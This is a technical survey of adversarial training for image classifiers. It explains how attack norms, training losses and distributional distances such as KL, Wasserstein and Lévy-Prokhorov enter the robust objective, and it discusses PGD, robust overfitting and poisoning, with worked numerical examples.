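# Mixing distance measures in adversarial training: attack norms, training losses and distributional uncertainty

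## Where distance measures enter the adversarial training objective

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that it keeps working when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. It first changes each training input, within a fixed limit, in whatever way most increases the model's error, and then fits the model to the changed inputs instead of the originals. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, because a change to an image too faint for a person to notice is often enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

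Adversarial training sets a fixed limit on how much an attack can change an input, which requires a distance measure for the size of the change. A second measure scores how wrong the model's answer is, and a third, often implicit, compares the model's training data with the data it will later be used on. Mixing distance measures means choosing these three separately, or using several measures for the same purpose.

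### The min-max objective

Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ is trained on $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the model does on one example. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.105 when $p_y$ is 0.9 and 0.511 when it is 0.6. People care about the number of wrong answers, but that number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training uses cross-entropy as a smooth surrogate loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the sample, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$, which is called the empirical risk.

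The standard adversarial objective puts a maximum inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the version that replaces the sample average with an expectation over the data distribution, and traced formulas of this type back to Abraham Wald's statistical work of the 1930s and 1940s. The inner maximisation searches for the worst perturbation $\delta_i$ of each input with the model fixed, the outer minimisation updates $\theta$, and $\epsilon$ is the attack budget. If the inner maximum is small at some input, no perturbation within the budget can cause a large loss there, whichever attack produced it, but a perturbation outside the ball still could.

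The shape of the ball depends on the attack norm. For a perturbation with coordinates $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d$,

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_j |\delta_j|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|.$$

An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common l-infinity budget is 8/255. Shifting every number by that amount gives a change with an l-infinity norm of 0.031, an l2 norm of 1.74 and an l1 norm of 96.4. If a single number changes from 0 to 1 instead, all three norms equal 1. An l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 therefore contains the faint change to the whole image but not the large change to one number, while an l2 ball of radius 1 contains only the large one.

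### Projected gradient descent

The inner maximisation is hard. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, cite a proof that it is NP-hard for deep networks, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD (strictly an ascent, since the steps raise the loss). Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, write out the l-infinity version, which amounts to this:

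1. Start at a random point in the ball around the training input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with $\theta$ fixed.
3. Move every coordinate by a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip any coordinate that has moved further than $\epsilon$ back to the edge of the ball.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times, then train on the last point.

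For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Suppose the random start moves a pixel from 100 to 105. If the gradient stays positive, the next two steps take it to 107 and then 109, which exceeds the budget, so clipping returns it to 108. With an l2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks an overlong perturbation to length $\epsilon$. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) points out that most other distances have no known formula for the projection. This probably partly explains why experiments seldom use distances other than l1, l2 and l-infinity.

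How close PGD comes to the true maximum has to be judged by experiment. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The endpoints were far apart, but their losses clustered tightly with no outliers. From this, the researchers conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Liang and colleagues are less optimistic. They examined two of the searches inside AutoAttack, the evaluation suite from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which runs four attacks with fixed settings and scores each input by the worst result. When allowed more iterations, the searches often found their best perturbations after the default settings would have stopped them.

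A poor inner search can leave the trained network vulnerable to stronger attacks. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, a wide network with ordinary training classified 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 3.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. When they trained the same network on perturbations from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large gradient step, its accuracy was 95.1% against FGSM but 0.0% against PGD. Training on PGD perturbations raised accuracy against the 20-step attack to 45.8%, but lowered accuracy on clean images to 87.3%.

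### Why the update may use the worst perturbation

The inner maximum is a function of $\theta$. By Danskin's theorem, where only one perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, the gradient of this function equals the gradient of $L$ at $\delta^*$ with $\delta^*$ held fixed. An ordinary gradient step on the perturbed inputs is therefore a step on the min-max objective, provided that the attack maximised the same loss that the step reduces.

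The theorem needs exact maximisers and a smooth loss. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, PGD does not supply exact maximisers, and the common ReLU units make the loss non-smooth. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gave a counterexample to their corollary that any nonzero gradient at a maximiser gives a direction in which the robust loss falls. The corollary can fail when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, a step that makes the model less sensitive to one of them can make it more sensitive to another.

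Even in a model with one parameter, a gradient step computed at a worst-case perturbation can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose two perturbations give losses of $1 + \theta$ and $1 - 2\theta$. At $\theta = 0$ both losses equal 1, so an attack may return either perturbation. If it returns the one with loss $1 + \theta$, the gradient is 1 and the update lowers $\theta$ to $-t$ for some $t > 0$. The loss at that perturbation falls to $1 - t$, but the loss at the other rises to $1 + 2t$. The worst-case loss therefore increases by $2t$, however small the step.

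The damage seems limited in practice. Latorre et al. built an update that takes several maximisers into account, and on CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster than the PGD baseline in the early stages of training. But PGD training still performed better for networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation (a common rescaling layer), and they report that current theory cannot explain why. The single-loss objective therefore has reasonable theoretical support, though a good deal of its success remains unexplained. That support does not carry over directly to an objective that uses different losses for the attack and the update, because the perturbation the attack finds may not maximise the loss that the update reduces.

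### Inputs, outputs and data distributions

A slightly more general formula shows every place where a measure can go. Write $\hat P_n$ for the empirical distribution, which puts probability $1/n$ on each training example, and let $D$ be some distance between distributions:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\, D(Q, \hat P_n) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

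The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures how far an attacker has moved a single input, and the loss $L$ measures how far the model's prediction is from its target. $D$ measures how far a data distribution $Q$ is from $\hat P_n$, the empirical distribution of the training sample. The distributions within radius $\rho$ of $\hat P_n$ form the ambiguity set. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the worst expected loss over such a set. When $\rho = 0$, the set contains only $\hat P_n$, and the formula reduces to the standard objective.

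KL divergence can occupy two of these places, which is a reliable source of muddle. For two lists of probabilities $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

KL divergence can compare two model predictions or two data distributions. Suppose a model gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) on a clean image and (0.6, 0.4) on the perturbed one. The divergence is 0.226 from clean to perturbed and 0.311 from perturbed to clean, so the order matters. When the first distribution puts all its probability on the correct label, the divergence equals the cross-entropy loss. For data distributions, the same formula compares how much weight each distribution gives to each example, and the result doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

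Empirical risk is an average of losses and contains no norm to swap, so the proposal to attack in one norm and minimise the empirical risk in another is similarly confused. Someone who asks for an "l2 outer distance" may want a different training loss, such as the squared error between predicted probabilities and the label; a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ on the model's weights, which is an extra term and measures neither data nor predictions; or a ball around the empirical distribution. These have different effects, and we can tell which one is meant only from the formula.

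The average of $n$ non-negative losses is the l1 norm of the list of losses, divided by $n$, and another norm of that list could be used instead. For losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, the average is 0.73 and the l-infinity norm is 2.0. Taking the l-infinity norm reweights the examples by putting all the weight on the worst one, so it is a choice about data distributions.

### The standard objective as a worst case over distributions

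There is one choice of $D$ for which a ball around the data and a ball around each input come to the same thing. A Wasserstein distance is the least cost of moving probability mass to turn one distribution into another. The infinity-Wasserstein distance, $W_\infty$, takes the cost to be the longest distance that any of the mass travels, under the best plan for moving it. With that definition,

$$\sup_{Q:\, W_\infty(Q, \hat P_n) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i),$$

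where the transport may move inputs but may not change labels.

Moving every training input to its own worst perturbation moves no mass further than $\epsilon$, so the resulting distribution lies in the ball. Its expected loss is the right-hand side, so the left-hand side is at least as large. Conversely, every distribution in the ball arises from a plan that spreads the mass of each $x_i$ over points within $\epsilon$ of it. None of those points has a loss above the maximum for $x_i$, so the distribution's expected loss cannot exceed the right-hand side.

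*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves the result for any starting distribution, assuming that the space of examples is closed and bounded and that the loss has no downward jumps at limit points (upper semicontinuity). It credits Gao and colleagues with discovering the result, first for discrete distributions in 2017 and later in general. Such conditions deserve some attention because, according to *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022), the literature contains many subtly different definitions of adversarial risk, some of them not rigorous.

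The standard adversarial objective corresponds specifically to $W_\infty$, which limits the largest distance any point moves, whereas the 1-Wasserstein distance limits the average. Suppose two training points lie 0.2 and 0.8 from the model's decision boundary, the radius is 0.5, and a point on the boundary counts as an error. Under the standard objective, only the nearer point can reach the boundary, so the error rate is one half. Under the 1-Wasserstein distance, both points can reach it, because the average distance moved is (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5, and the error rate is 1. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves more generally that, at the same radius, the worst-case risk under a Wasserstein distance of finite order is at least the worst-case risk under $W_\infty$.

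*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) uses this equality to show that adversarial training on poisoned data minimises an upper bound on the ordinary risk for the original data, if the poisoning moved the distribution no further than the budget. The equality also implies that if $D$ is $W_\infty$ with the same norm as the attack, the radii add, so a distributional radius of 4/255 and an attack budget of 4/255 give a standard objective with a budget of 8/255. To produce more than a standard objective with a larger budget, $D$ must allow a different kind of change to the distribution. For example, a KL ball around the data changes the weights of the training points but leaves the points where they are, whereas the $W_\infty$ ball lets the points move while each keeps its weight of $1/n$.

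### Robust overfitting

Both sides of the equality refer to the training sample. Neither ensures that a model which withstands attacks on its training inputs will withstand them on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, discovered that continued training can make robust performance on new inputs worse. In ordinary deep learning, longer training tends to improve test performance or at least to do no harm. In adversarial training they found that robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then fell, while the robust loss on the training images went on falling. They named this robust overfitting. Their results, with error rates converted to accuracies, were:

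| Dataset | Attack norm | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | l-infinity | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| SVHN | l2 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | l2 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | l2 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

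The "best" column slightly overstates robust accuracy, because they picked the peak using the test set. Early stopping still works without that advantage. With 1,000 training images held back to decide when to stop, a smaller CIFAR-10 network reached 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% at its best point. Penalties on the weights did worse, with robust accuracy at the end of training of 47.0% for the best l1 penalty and 44.8% for the best l2 penalty.

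The discovery also weakened claims for new training losses. TRADES, whose objective balances clean errors against robust ones, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10. With the same architecture and 20-step attack, Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from plain PGD training by keeping the best checkpoint. A comparison between two losses or norms therefore means little unless training stopped by the same rule for both models.

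Singla and colleagues later replaced ReLU with SiLU, a smoother activation function, and the gap between robust training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank from 33.2 percentage points to 7.2. The gap shrank only because robust training accuracy fell from 82.5% to 56.2%; final robust test accuracy also fell slightly, from 49.3% to 48.9%. On CIFAR-100, final robust test accuracy rose from 18.8% to 24.3%, but the ReLU network had reached 25.9% at its best checkpoint.

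Single-step training has a separate fault, catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks abruptly drops to nearly zero. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes this from the gradual decline that Rice and colleagues found, known as robust overfitting, which is still an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists explanations based on training dynamics, the stability of the learning algorithm and the complexity of what the network has to represent. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure mode of adversarial training, which early stopping and averaging weights during training only partly relieve.

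## Deciding which uncertainty the objective must cover

The attack budget limits what an attacker can do to an input. It doesn't cover uncertainty about which inputs will appear, so robust overfitting can still occur. A distance between distributions can cover that uncertainty, but the usual distances allow very different changes to the data, so it makes sense to decide what the distance is for before choosing one.

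*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty. In evasion, an attacker or ordinary noise slightly perturbs the inputs, usually at test time. In poisoning, someone changes a small share of the training points, perhaps drastically. The paper cites a case in which altering 1% of the labels on emails completely fooled commercial spam filters. The third source is sampling error, which remains even if nobody tampers with the data.

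The attacker may also use a norm that the model wasn't trained against. No distance between distributions removes this uncertainty, because KL divergence ignores how far apart inputs are, and a Wasserstein distance needs a norm to measure how far each input moves. Training on l2 perturbations therefore covers l-infinity perturbations only where the two balls overlap. Training against several norms addresses the problem more directly.

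### Changing the weights of the training points

A KL ball of radius $\rho$ around the sample contains the distributions $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P_n) \le \rho$. If $Q$ puts any probability outside the sample, the divergence is infinite, so $Q$ can only reweight the examples. Write $r_i$ for the weight of example $i$ relative to its original $1/n$, and $L_i$ for its loss. The worst case over the ball is then

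$$\max_{r \ge 0} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i L_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i = 1, \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i \ln r_i \le \rho.$$

In the solution, each weight is proportional to $e^{L_i/\lambda}$, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the weights lie on the boundary of the ball. For losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0 and a radius of 0.40, $\lambda$ is 1 and the three examples get probabilities of 0.115, 0.115 and 0.770. The expected loss rises from 0.73 to 1.56. The inputs themselves do not change, so the ball gives no protection against a perturbed test input.

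The ball also leaves out the true distribution if it has a density. A distribution with a density gives no probability to any single point, whereas the sample puts all its probability on $n$ points. Each therefore puts probability where the other has none, so the KL divergence is infinite in both directions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) note in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that KL balls around the sample contain such a distribution with probability 0.

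That sounds fatal for KL as a guard against sampling error, but it isn't. A training objective needs a worst-case loss that exceeds the true expected loss, and it can have one even when the ball misses the true distribution. The Pearson divergence, a relative of KL that averages $(r_i - 1)^2$, makes this easy to see. As long as no weight reaches zero, its worst case is

$$\bar L + \sqrt{\rho}\, s,$$

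where $\bar L$ is the mean of the losses and $s$ their standard deviation. If $\rho = c/n$, the extra term is $\sqrt{c}\, s/\sqrt{n}$, or $\sqrt{c}$ standard errors of the mean, which is an ordinary statistical allowance for a finite sample. Bennouna and colleagues in fact rate KL above Wasserstein distances for this purpose when nobody has corrupted the data.

### When reweighting returns the same classifier

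In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), Hu, Niu and colleagues proved that, for classification, a KL ball whose radius stays fixed as the sample grows can provide no protection against a real change in the data between training and use.

Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Because all errors have the same loss, the worst reweighting raises their weights by the same factor, and the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary one. With a KL radius of 0.5, an ordinary error rate of 10% gives a worst-case rate of about 50%, and 20% gives about 66%. The classifier with the lower ordinary error rate also has the lower worst-case rate, so both criteria pick the same one. At this radius, however, the worst-case rate reaches 100% when the ordinary error rate is about 61%, and classifiers above that point all have the same worst-case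 rate.

Training uses a surrogate loss instead, for which the result needs stronger conditions. One version assumes that we know the true density, that the model can represent any function, and that the loss is classification-calibrated, meaning that minimising it with such a model also minimises the error rate, as is true of cross-entropy. Under these assumptions, divergence-based DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier for the training distribution.

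Hu and colleagues proved a weaker result for a finite sample and a limited model with a single real-valued output. Any stationary point of the DRO objective is also a stationary point of empirical risk minimisation with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. The resulting classifier can differ from the one the original loss would give. But under mild conditions the steeper loss is still calibrated for the training distribution, so the classifier is not necessarily more robust to a shift.

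Their experiments with linear models fit this. At a KL radius of 0.5, reweighting individual examples raised the ordinary error rate from 25.2% to 30.8% on a set of satellite images and from 10.0% to 11.5% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They addressed this by reweighting whole groups of examples, such as classes, so that the worst-case weights could no longer concentrate on the misclassified examples alone. On a letter-recognition task, the grouped version lowered the worst error rate under reweighted classes from 36.6% with plain training to 22.5%, but raised the ordinary error rate from 14.3% to 19.3%. On the satellite images, it did not improve the worst error rate (39.6% against 39.5%). The grouped version also requires knowing which groups will become more common.

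The first result requires only that the loss be 0 or 1, so it also applies to attacked inputs if an image counts as an error whenever some perturbation within the attack budget changes its classification. Placing a KL ball around the data then leaves the ranking of classifiers by robust accuracy unchanged, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%. Any benefit from adding the ball must therefore come from the surrogate loss or sampling error.

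### Moving the inputs

A Wasserstein ball can separate two classifiers that make equally many training errors. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, proved that for a small enough radius $\epsilon$, with a limit on the average distance moved, the worst-case error rate is

$$\text{training error rate} + \frac{\epsilon}{\eta},$$

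where $\eta$ is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest correctly classified point. Take ten training points, all classified correctly, and a radius of 0.01. If the nearest point lies 0.1 from the boundary, the worst-case error rate is 10%, and if it lies 0.2 away, 5%. Minimising the worst case therefore favours a wide margin, which reweighting cannot do with this loss.

Because it moves points, the ball can also contain a distribution with a density. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a radius for the 1-Wasserstein distance at which it does so with probability at least $1-\beta$. For inputs with $m$ dimensions ($m \ne 2$) and a large enough sample, the radius is

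$$\epsilon_n(\beta) = \left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\, n}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)},$$

with constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ that do not depend on $n$. The distribution must have light tails, as bounded pixel values always do. For $m$ above 2, halving the radius takes $2^m$ times as much data, which is 1,024 times for ten dimensions. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image it is roughly $10^{925}$ times. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, quote an estimate that CIFAR-10 images really vary along only about 26 dimensions. Even at that dimension, halving the radius would take 67 million times as much data.

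Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn against using this radius in practice because it is larger than necessary. A smaller ball may still give a valid bound on the loss, so they recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping. The guarantee concerns only where the true distribution lies, so it still holds when the loss includes an inner maximisation. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) shows this for logistic regression.

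Later results get a better rate by bounding the loss directly, without requiring the ball to contain the true distribution. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) showed that the worst-case loss around the true distribution exceeds the worst-case loss around the sample by at most a term of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of parameters. The conditions include a bounded set of parameters and a loss that changes at a limited rate as the parameters change. This rate doesn't depend on the input dimension, but a network with 10 million parameters and 50,000 training images has $\sqrt{k/n} \approx 14$, which is too large to be useful when the loss is usually well below 5. Sinha and colleagues concede that the bounds may be too large for applications where security matters.

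*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) cites Gao's *Finite-sample guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization* (2023), whose bounds also break the "curse of dimensionality". Such bounds still need assumptions. Liu and colleagues note that a 2024 bound by Azizian and colleagues requires a bounded loss with a limited slope.

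Bennouna and colleagues and Liu and colleagues write that Wasserstein DRO ignores sampling error. This seems too strong as a claim about the distance, since the guarantee above is about sampling error, but it is a mostly fair description of adversarial training. If the sample lies $\epsilon_n$ from the true distribution and an attacker can move that distribution by a further $\rho$, then by the triangle inequality the radius should be $\rho + \epsilon_n$. Setting it to the attack budget alone leaves no allowance for sampling error. Liu and colleagues found that Wasserstein training with that radius showed the usual robust overfitting.

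### Letting a few points move anywhere

None of these balls models poisoning well. Suppose poisoning moves 1% of images as far as the pixel range allows, which is an l2 distance of $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. A 1-Wasserstein ball needs a radius of 0.55 to cover this, but that radius also allows every image in the sample to move by 0.55. The ball also doesn't cover flipped labels if the transport cost forbids label changes, as it usually does in adversarial training.

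A small KL ball around a poisoned sample can contain the sample without its poisoned points, since deleting 1% of the sample gives a divergence of only $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$. But no distribution in the ball restores the original points, and the worst case over the ball gives extra weight to examples with high losses, which may well be the poisoned ones.

The Lévy-Prokhorov distance suits this problem better. Bennouna and colleagues use a version that fixes a set $\mathcal N$ of permitted perturbations and measures the smallest share of probability that has to move by more than $\mathcal N$ permits:

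$$\mathrm{LP}_{\mathcal N}(\hat P_n, Q) = \inf_{\pi} \; \pi\{(z,z') : z'-z \notin \mathcal N\},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the plans for moving $\hat P_n$ onto $Q$, and $z$ is an example with its label. In a ball of radius $\alpha$, every point can make a permitted move and a share $\alpha$ of the probability can go anywhere. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\mathcal N$ equal to the attack ball, the worst case is the standard adversarial objective.

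If the loss has a largest value $M$, the worst case for a positive $\alpha$ raises the loss to $M$ on the share $\alpha$ of points with the smallest losses after a permitted move, because those losses can increase the most. Suppose three points have losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.0 under the ordinary attack, $M$ is 5 and $\alpha$ is 1/3. The first point moves to the worst place available, and the average loss rises from 0.83 to $(5 + 0.4 + 2)/3 = 2.47$. In a poisoning attack, the sample itself is the altered distribution, so the ball must contain the clean distribution, which it does as long as the attacker changed no more than a share $\alpha$ of the points.

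This distance does little to cover sampling error. Unless $\alpha$ is large, it covers that error only if most new images lie within the attack budget of some training image, and in high dimensions few do. Bennouna and colleagues therefore combine it with a KL budget.

### A budget for each point or a budget on average

A Wasserstein distance of finite order limits the total cost of moving the data, so an attack can spend more on some points than on others. The worst case looks like a search over all possible distributions, but a Lagrange multiplier breaks it into one problem per training point. Let $c(x', x)$ be the cost of moving an input from $x$ to $x'$, let $W_c$ be the least average cost, and suppose that labels stay fixed. For any price $\lambda \ge 0$ and any $Q$ with $W_c(Q, \hat P_n) \le \rho$,

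$$\mathbb E_Q[L] \;\le\; \lambda\rho + \mathbb E_Q[L] - \lambda W_c(Q,\hat P_n) \;\le\; \lambda\rho + \frac1n\sum_i \max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y_i) - \lambda\, c(x',x_i)\big\}.$$

The first step uses only the fact that $Q$ is within budget. The second holds because the expected loss and the transport cost are both averages over the training points, so no plan can do better than picking the best destination for each point separately. Sinha and colleagues state a duality theorem showing that, for a continuous loss and cost, the best choice of $\lambda$ turns this upper bound into an equality.

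The same penalty weight $\lambda$ applies to every point. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the squared l2 distance and the loss rises linearly with slope $g$, a point moves $g/(2\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1$, a point with slope 1 moves 0.5 and a point with slope 3 moves 1.5. Under a per-point budget, both would move to the edge of their balls.

Sinha and colleagues fix $\lambda$ instead of $\rho$ and train on the inner maxima. They then compute the resulting budget as the average transport cost of the perturbations. If the loss is smooth in the input and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalty outweighs the curvature of the loss, so the inner problem has a single maximum, which gradient ascent finds. The inner maximisation is therefore exact for small perturbations, which PGD on an ordinary network cannot guarantee. ReLU units are not smooth, so Sinha and colleagues use a smooth alternative.

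On MNIST, the inner problem had the required shape for 98% of training images. The trained network classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly and withstood PGD attacks in both the l2 and l-infinity norms better than networks trained on PGD or single-step l2 perturbations. Training therefore gave some protection against attacks in a norm it had not used, though only for small perturbations of simple images. Defending against large perturbation budgets requires a small $\lambda$, and in that setting the method did worse than the alternatives.

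The standard objective fits the same form if moves within the attack budget cost nothing and longer moves cost an infinite amount. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, known as UDR, soften that boundary by letting the cost outside the ball rise at a finite rate. A simple cost of this kind is

$$c(x',x) = \frac{\max(0,\ \|x'-x\| - \epsilon)}{\tau}.$$

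A point leaves the ball only if each further unit of distance adds more than $\lambda/\tau$ to its loss, and the limit becomes hard again as $\tau$ approaches zero. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) explains how the framework also covers TRADES. Each training example includes a second copy of its input that the transport may not move, so the loss can compare the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed versions. Bui and colleagues report that the softened versions were more robust than the standard methods they extend.

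The choice of rule can change which errors an attack causes. Suppose three training points lie 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 from the decision boundary, the model classifies all of them correctly, and a point on the boundary counts as an error. With a budget of 0.3 for each point, only the nearest can reach the boundary. If the points can pool the same total of 0.9, the worst attack moves the nearest points first, as Ho-Nguyen and Wright showed in general. It uses 0.1 and 0.5 on the first two points and has 0.3 left, enough to move one third of the third point's probability. Such a split is possible for a distribution but not for an actual image. With squared distances, the total is $3 \times 0.3^2 = 0.27$. The first two points use 0.01 and 0.25, and the remaining 0.01 moves just over 1% of the third point's probability.

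| Rule | Point at 0.1 | Point at 0.5 | Point at 0.9 | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each distance at most 0.3 | all of it | none | none | 33% |
| Average squared distance at most 0.09 | all of it | all of it | 1.2% | 67% |
| Average distance at most 0.3 | all of it | all of it | 33% | 78% |

A limit per point better describes an attacker who submits one altered image at a time, because that attacker cannot offset a large change to one image with smaller changes to others. An average limit makes more sense for an attacker who controls many inputs and only has to keep the overall change small, but it is harder to enforce during training. PGD clips each image separately, whereas *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) points out that projecting onto a Wasserstein ball depends on data outside the current batch. Its method takes networks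 that already withstand pointwise attacks and fine-tunes them briefly against distributional attacks, to try to keep both kinds of robustness.

### Matching the distance to the uncertainty

The entries below assume that the distance surrounds the training sample and that the objective has no separate inner attack.

| Distance | Perturbed test inputs | Attack norm unknown in advance | Sampling error | Poisoned training points |
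|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | No, because inputs stay in place | No | Yes, with a radius that shrinks as $1/n$ | In part: it can drop bad points but cannot restore the originals |
| Infinity-Wasserstein | Yes, with a limit on every input | Only where the norm balls overlap | Only if new data lie within the radius of the sample | Only if every altered point moved less than the radius |
| Wasserstein of finite order | Yes, with a limit on the average | Only where the norm balls overlap | Yes, with extra radius; the rate is slow in high dimension unless the loss meets further conditions | At a radius that also lets all the other points move |
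| Lévy-Prokhorov | Yes, with a limit on all but a share $\alpha$ | Only where the norm balls overlap, apart from the share $\alpha$ | Only if most new data lie close to the sample | Yes, up to a share $\alpha$ |

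## Choosing the attack norm and the norm that regularises the weights

An attack budget and a Wasserstein ball both need a norm to measure how far an input moves. For a linear classifier, we can work out the effect of this choice exactly, because an attack bounded in one norm acts as a penalty on the weights in another.

### How an attack penalises the weights

Suppose the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, and the classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. The margin on an example is $y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,(w\cdot\delta)$. The dual norm of the weights is the largest value of $w\cdot\delta$ that a perturbation of size 1 can produce:

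$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta.$$

A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can do $\epsilon$ times as much, so the worst margin is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)\big) = y\,(w\cdot x) - \epsilon\|w\|_*.$$

With an l-infinity budget, the attacker moves every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, so the margin falls by $\epsilon$ times the l1 norm of the weights. With an l2 budget, the attacker moves the input along the weight vector, and the margin falls by $\epsilon$ times the l2 norm. With an l1 budget, the attacker changes only the coordinate with the largest weight, and the margin falls by $\epsilon$ times the l-infinity norm.

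Take an input $x = (1, 0.5)$ with label $+1$. The weights $(3, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$ both give it a margin of 3. With a budget of 0.5, the margins become:

| Attack norm | Norm of the weights that counts | Margin left with (3, 0) | Margin left with (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | l1 | 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.0 |
| l2 | l2 | 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 3 − 0.5 × 2.83 = 1.59 |
| l1 | l-infinity | 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.0 |

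The clean data gives no reason to prefer either classifier, but the one with all its weight on one coordinate is better against l-infinity attacks, and the one that spreads its weight is better against the other two.

For cross-entropy, the standard objective with a linear classifier is therefore

$$\min_w \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln\Big(1+e^{-y_i (w\cdot x_i)+\epsilon\|w\|_*}\Big),$$

which needs no inner search. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved that a closed form of this kind exists for any convex loss that meets a mild continuity condition.

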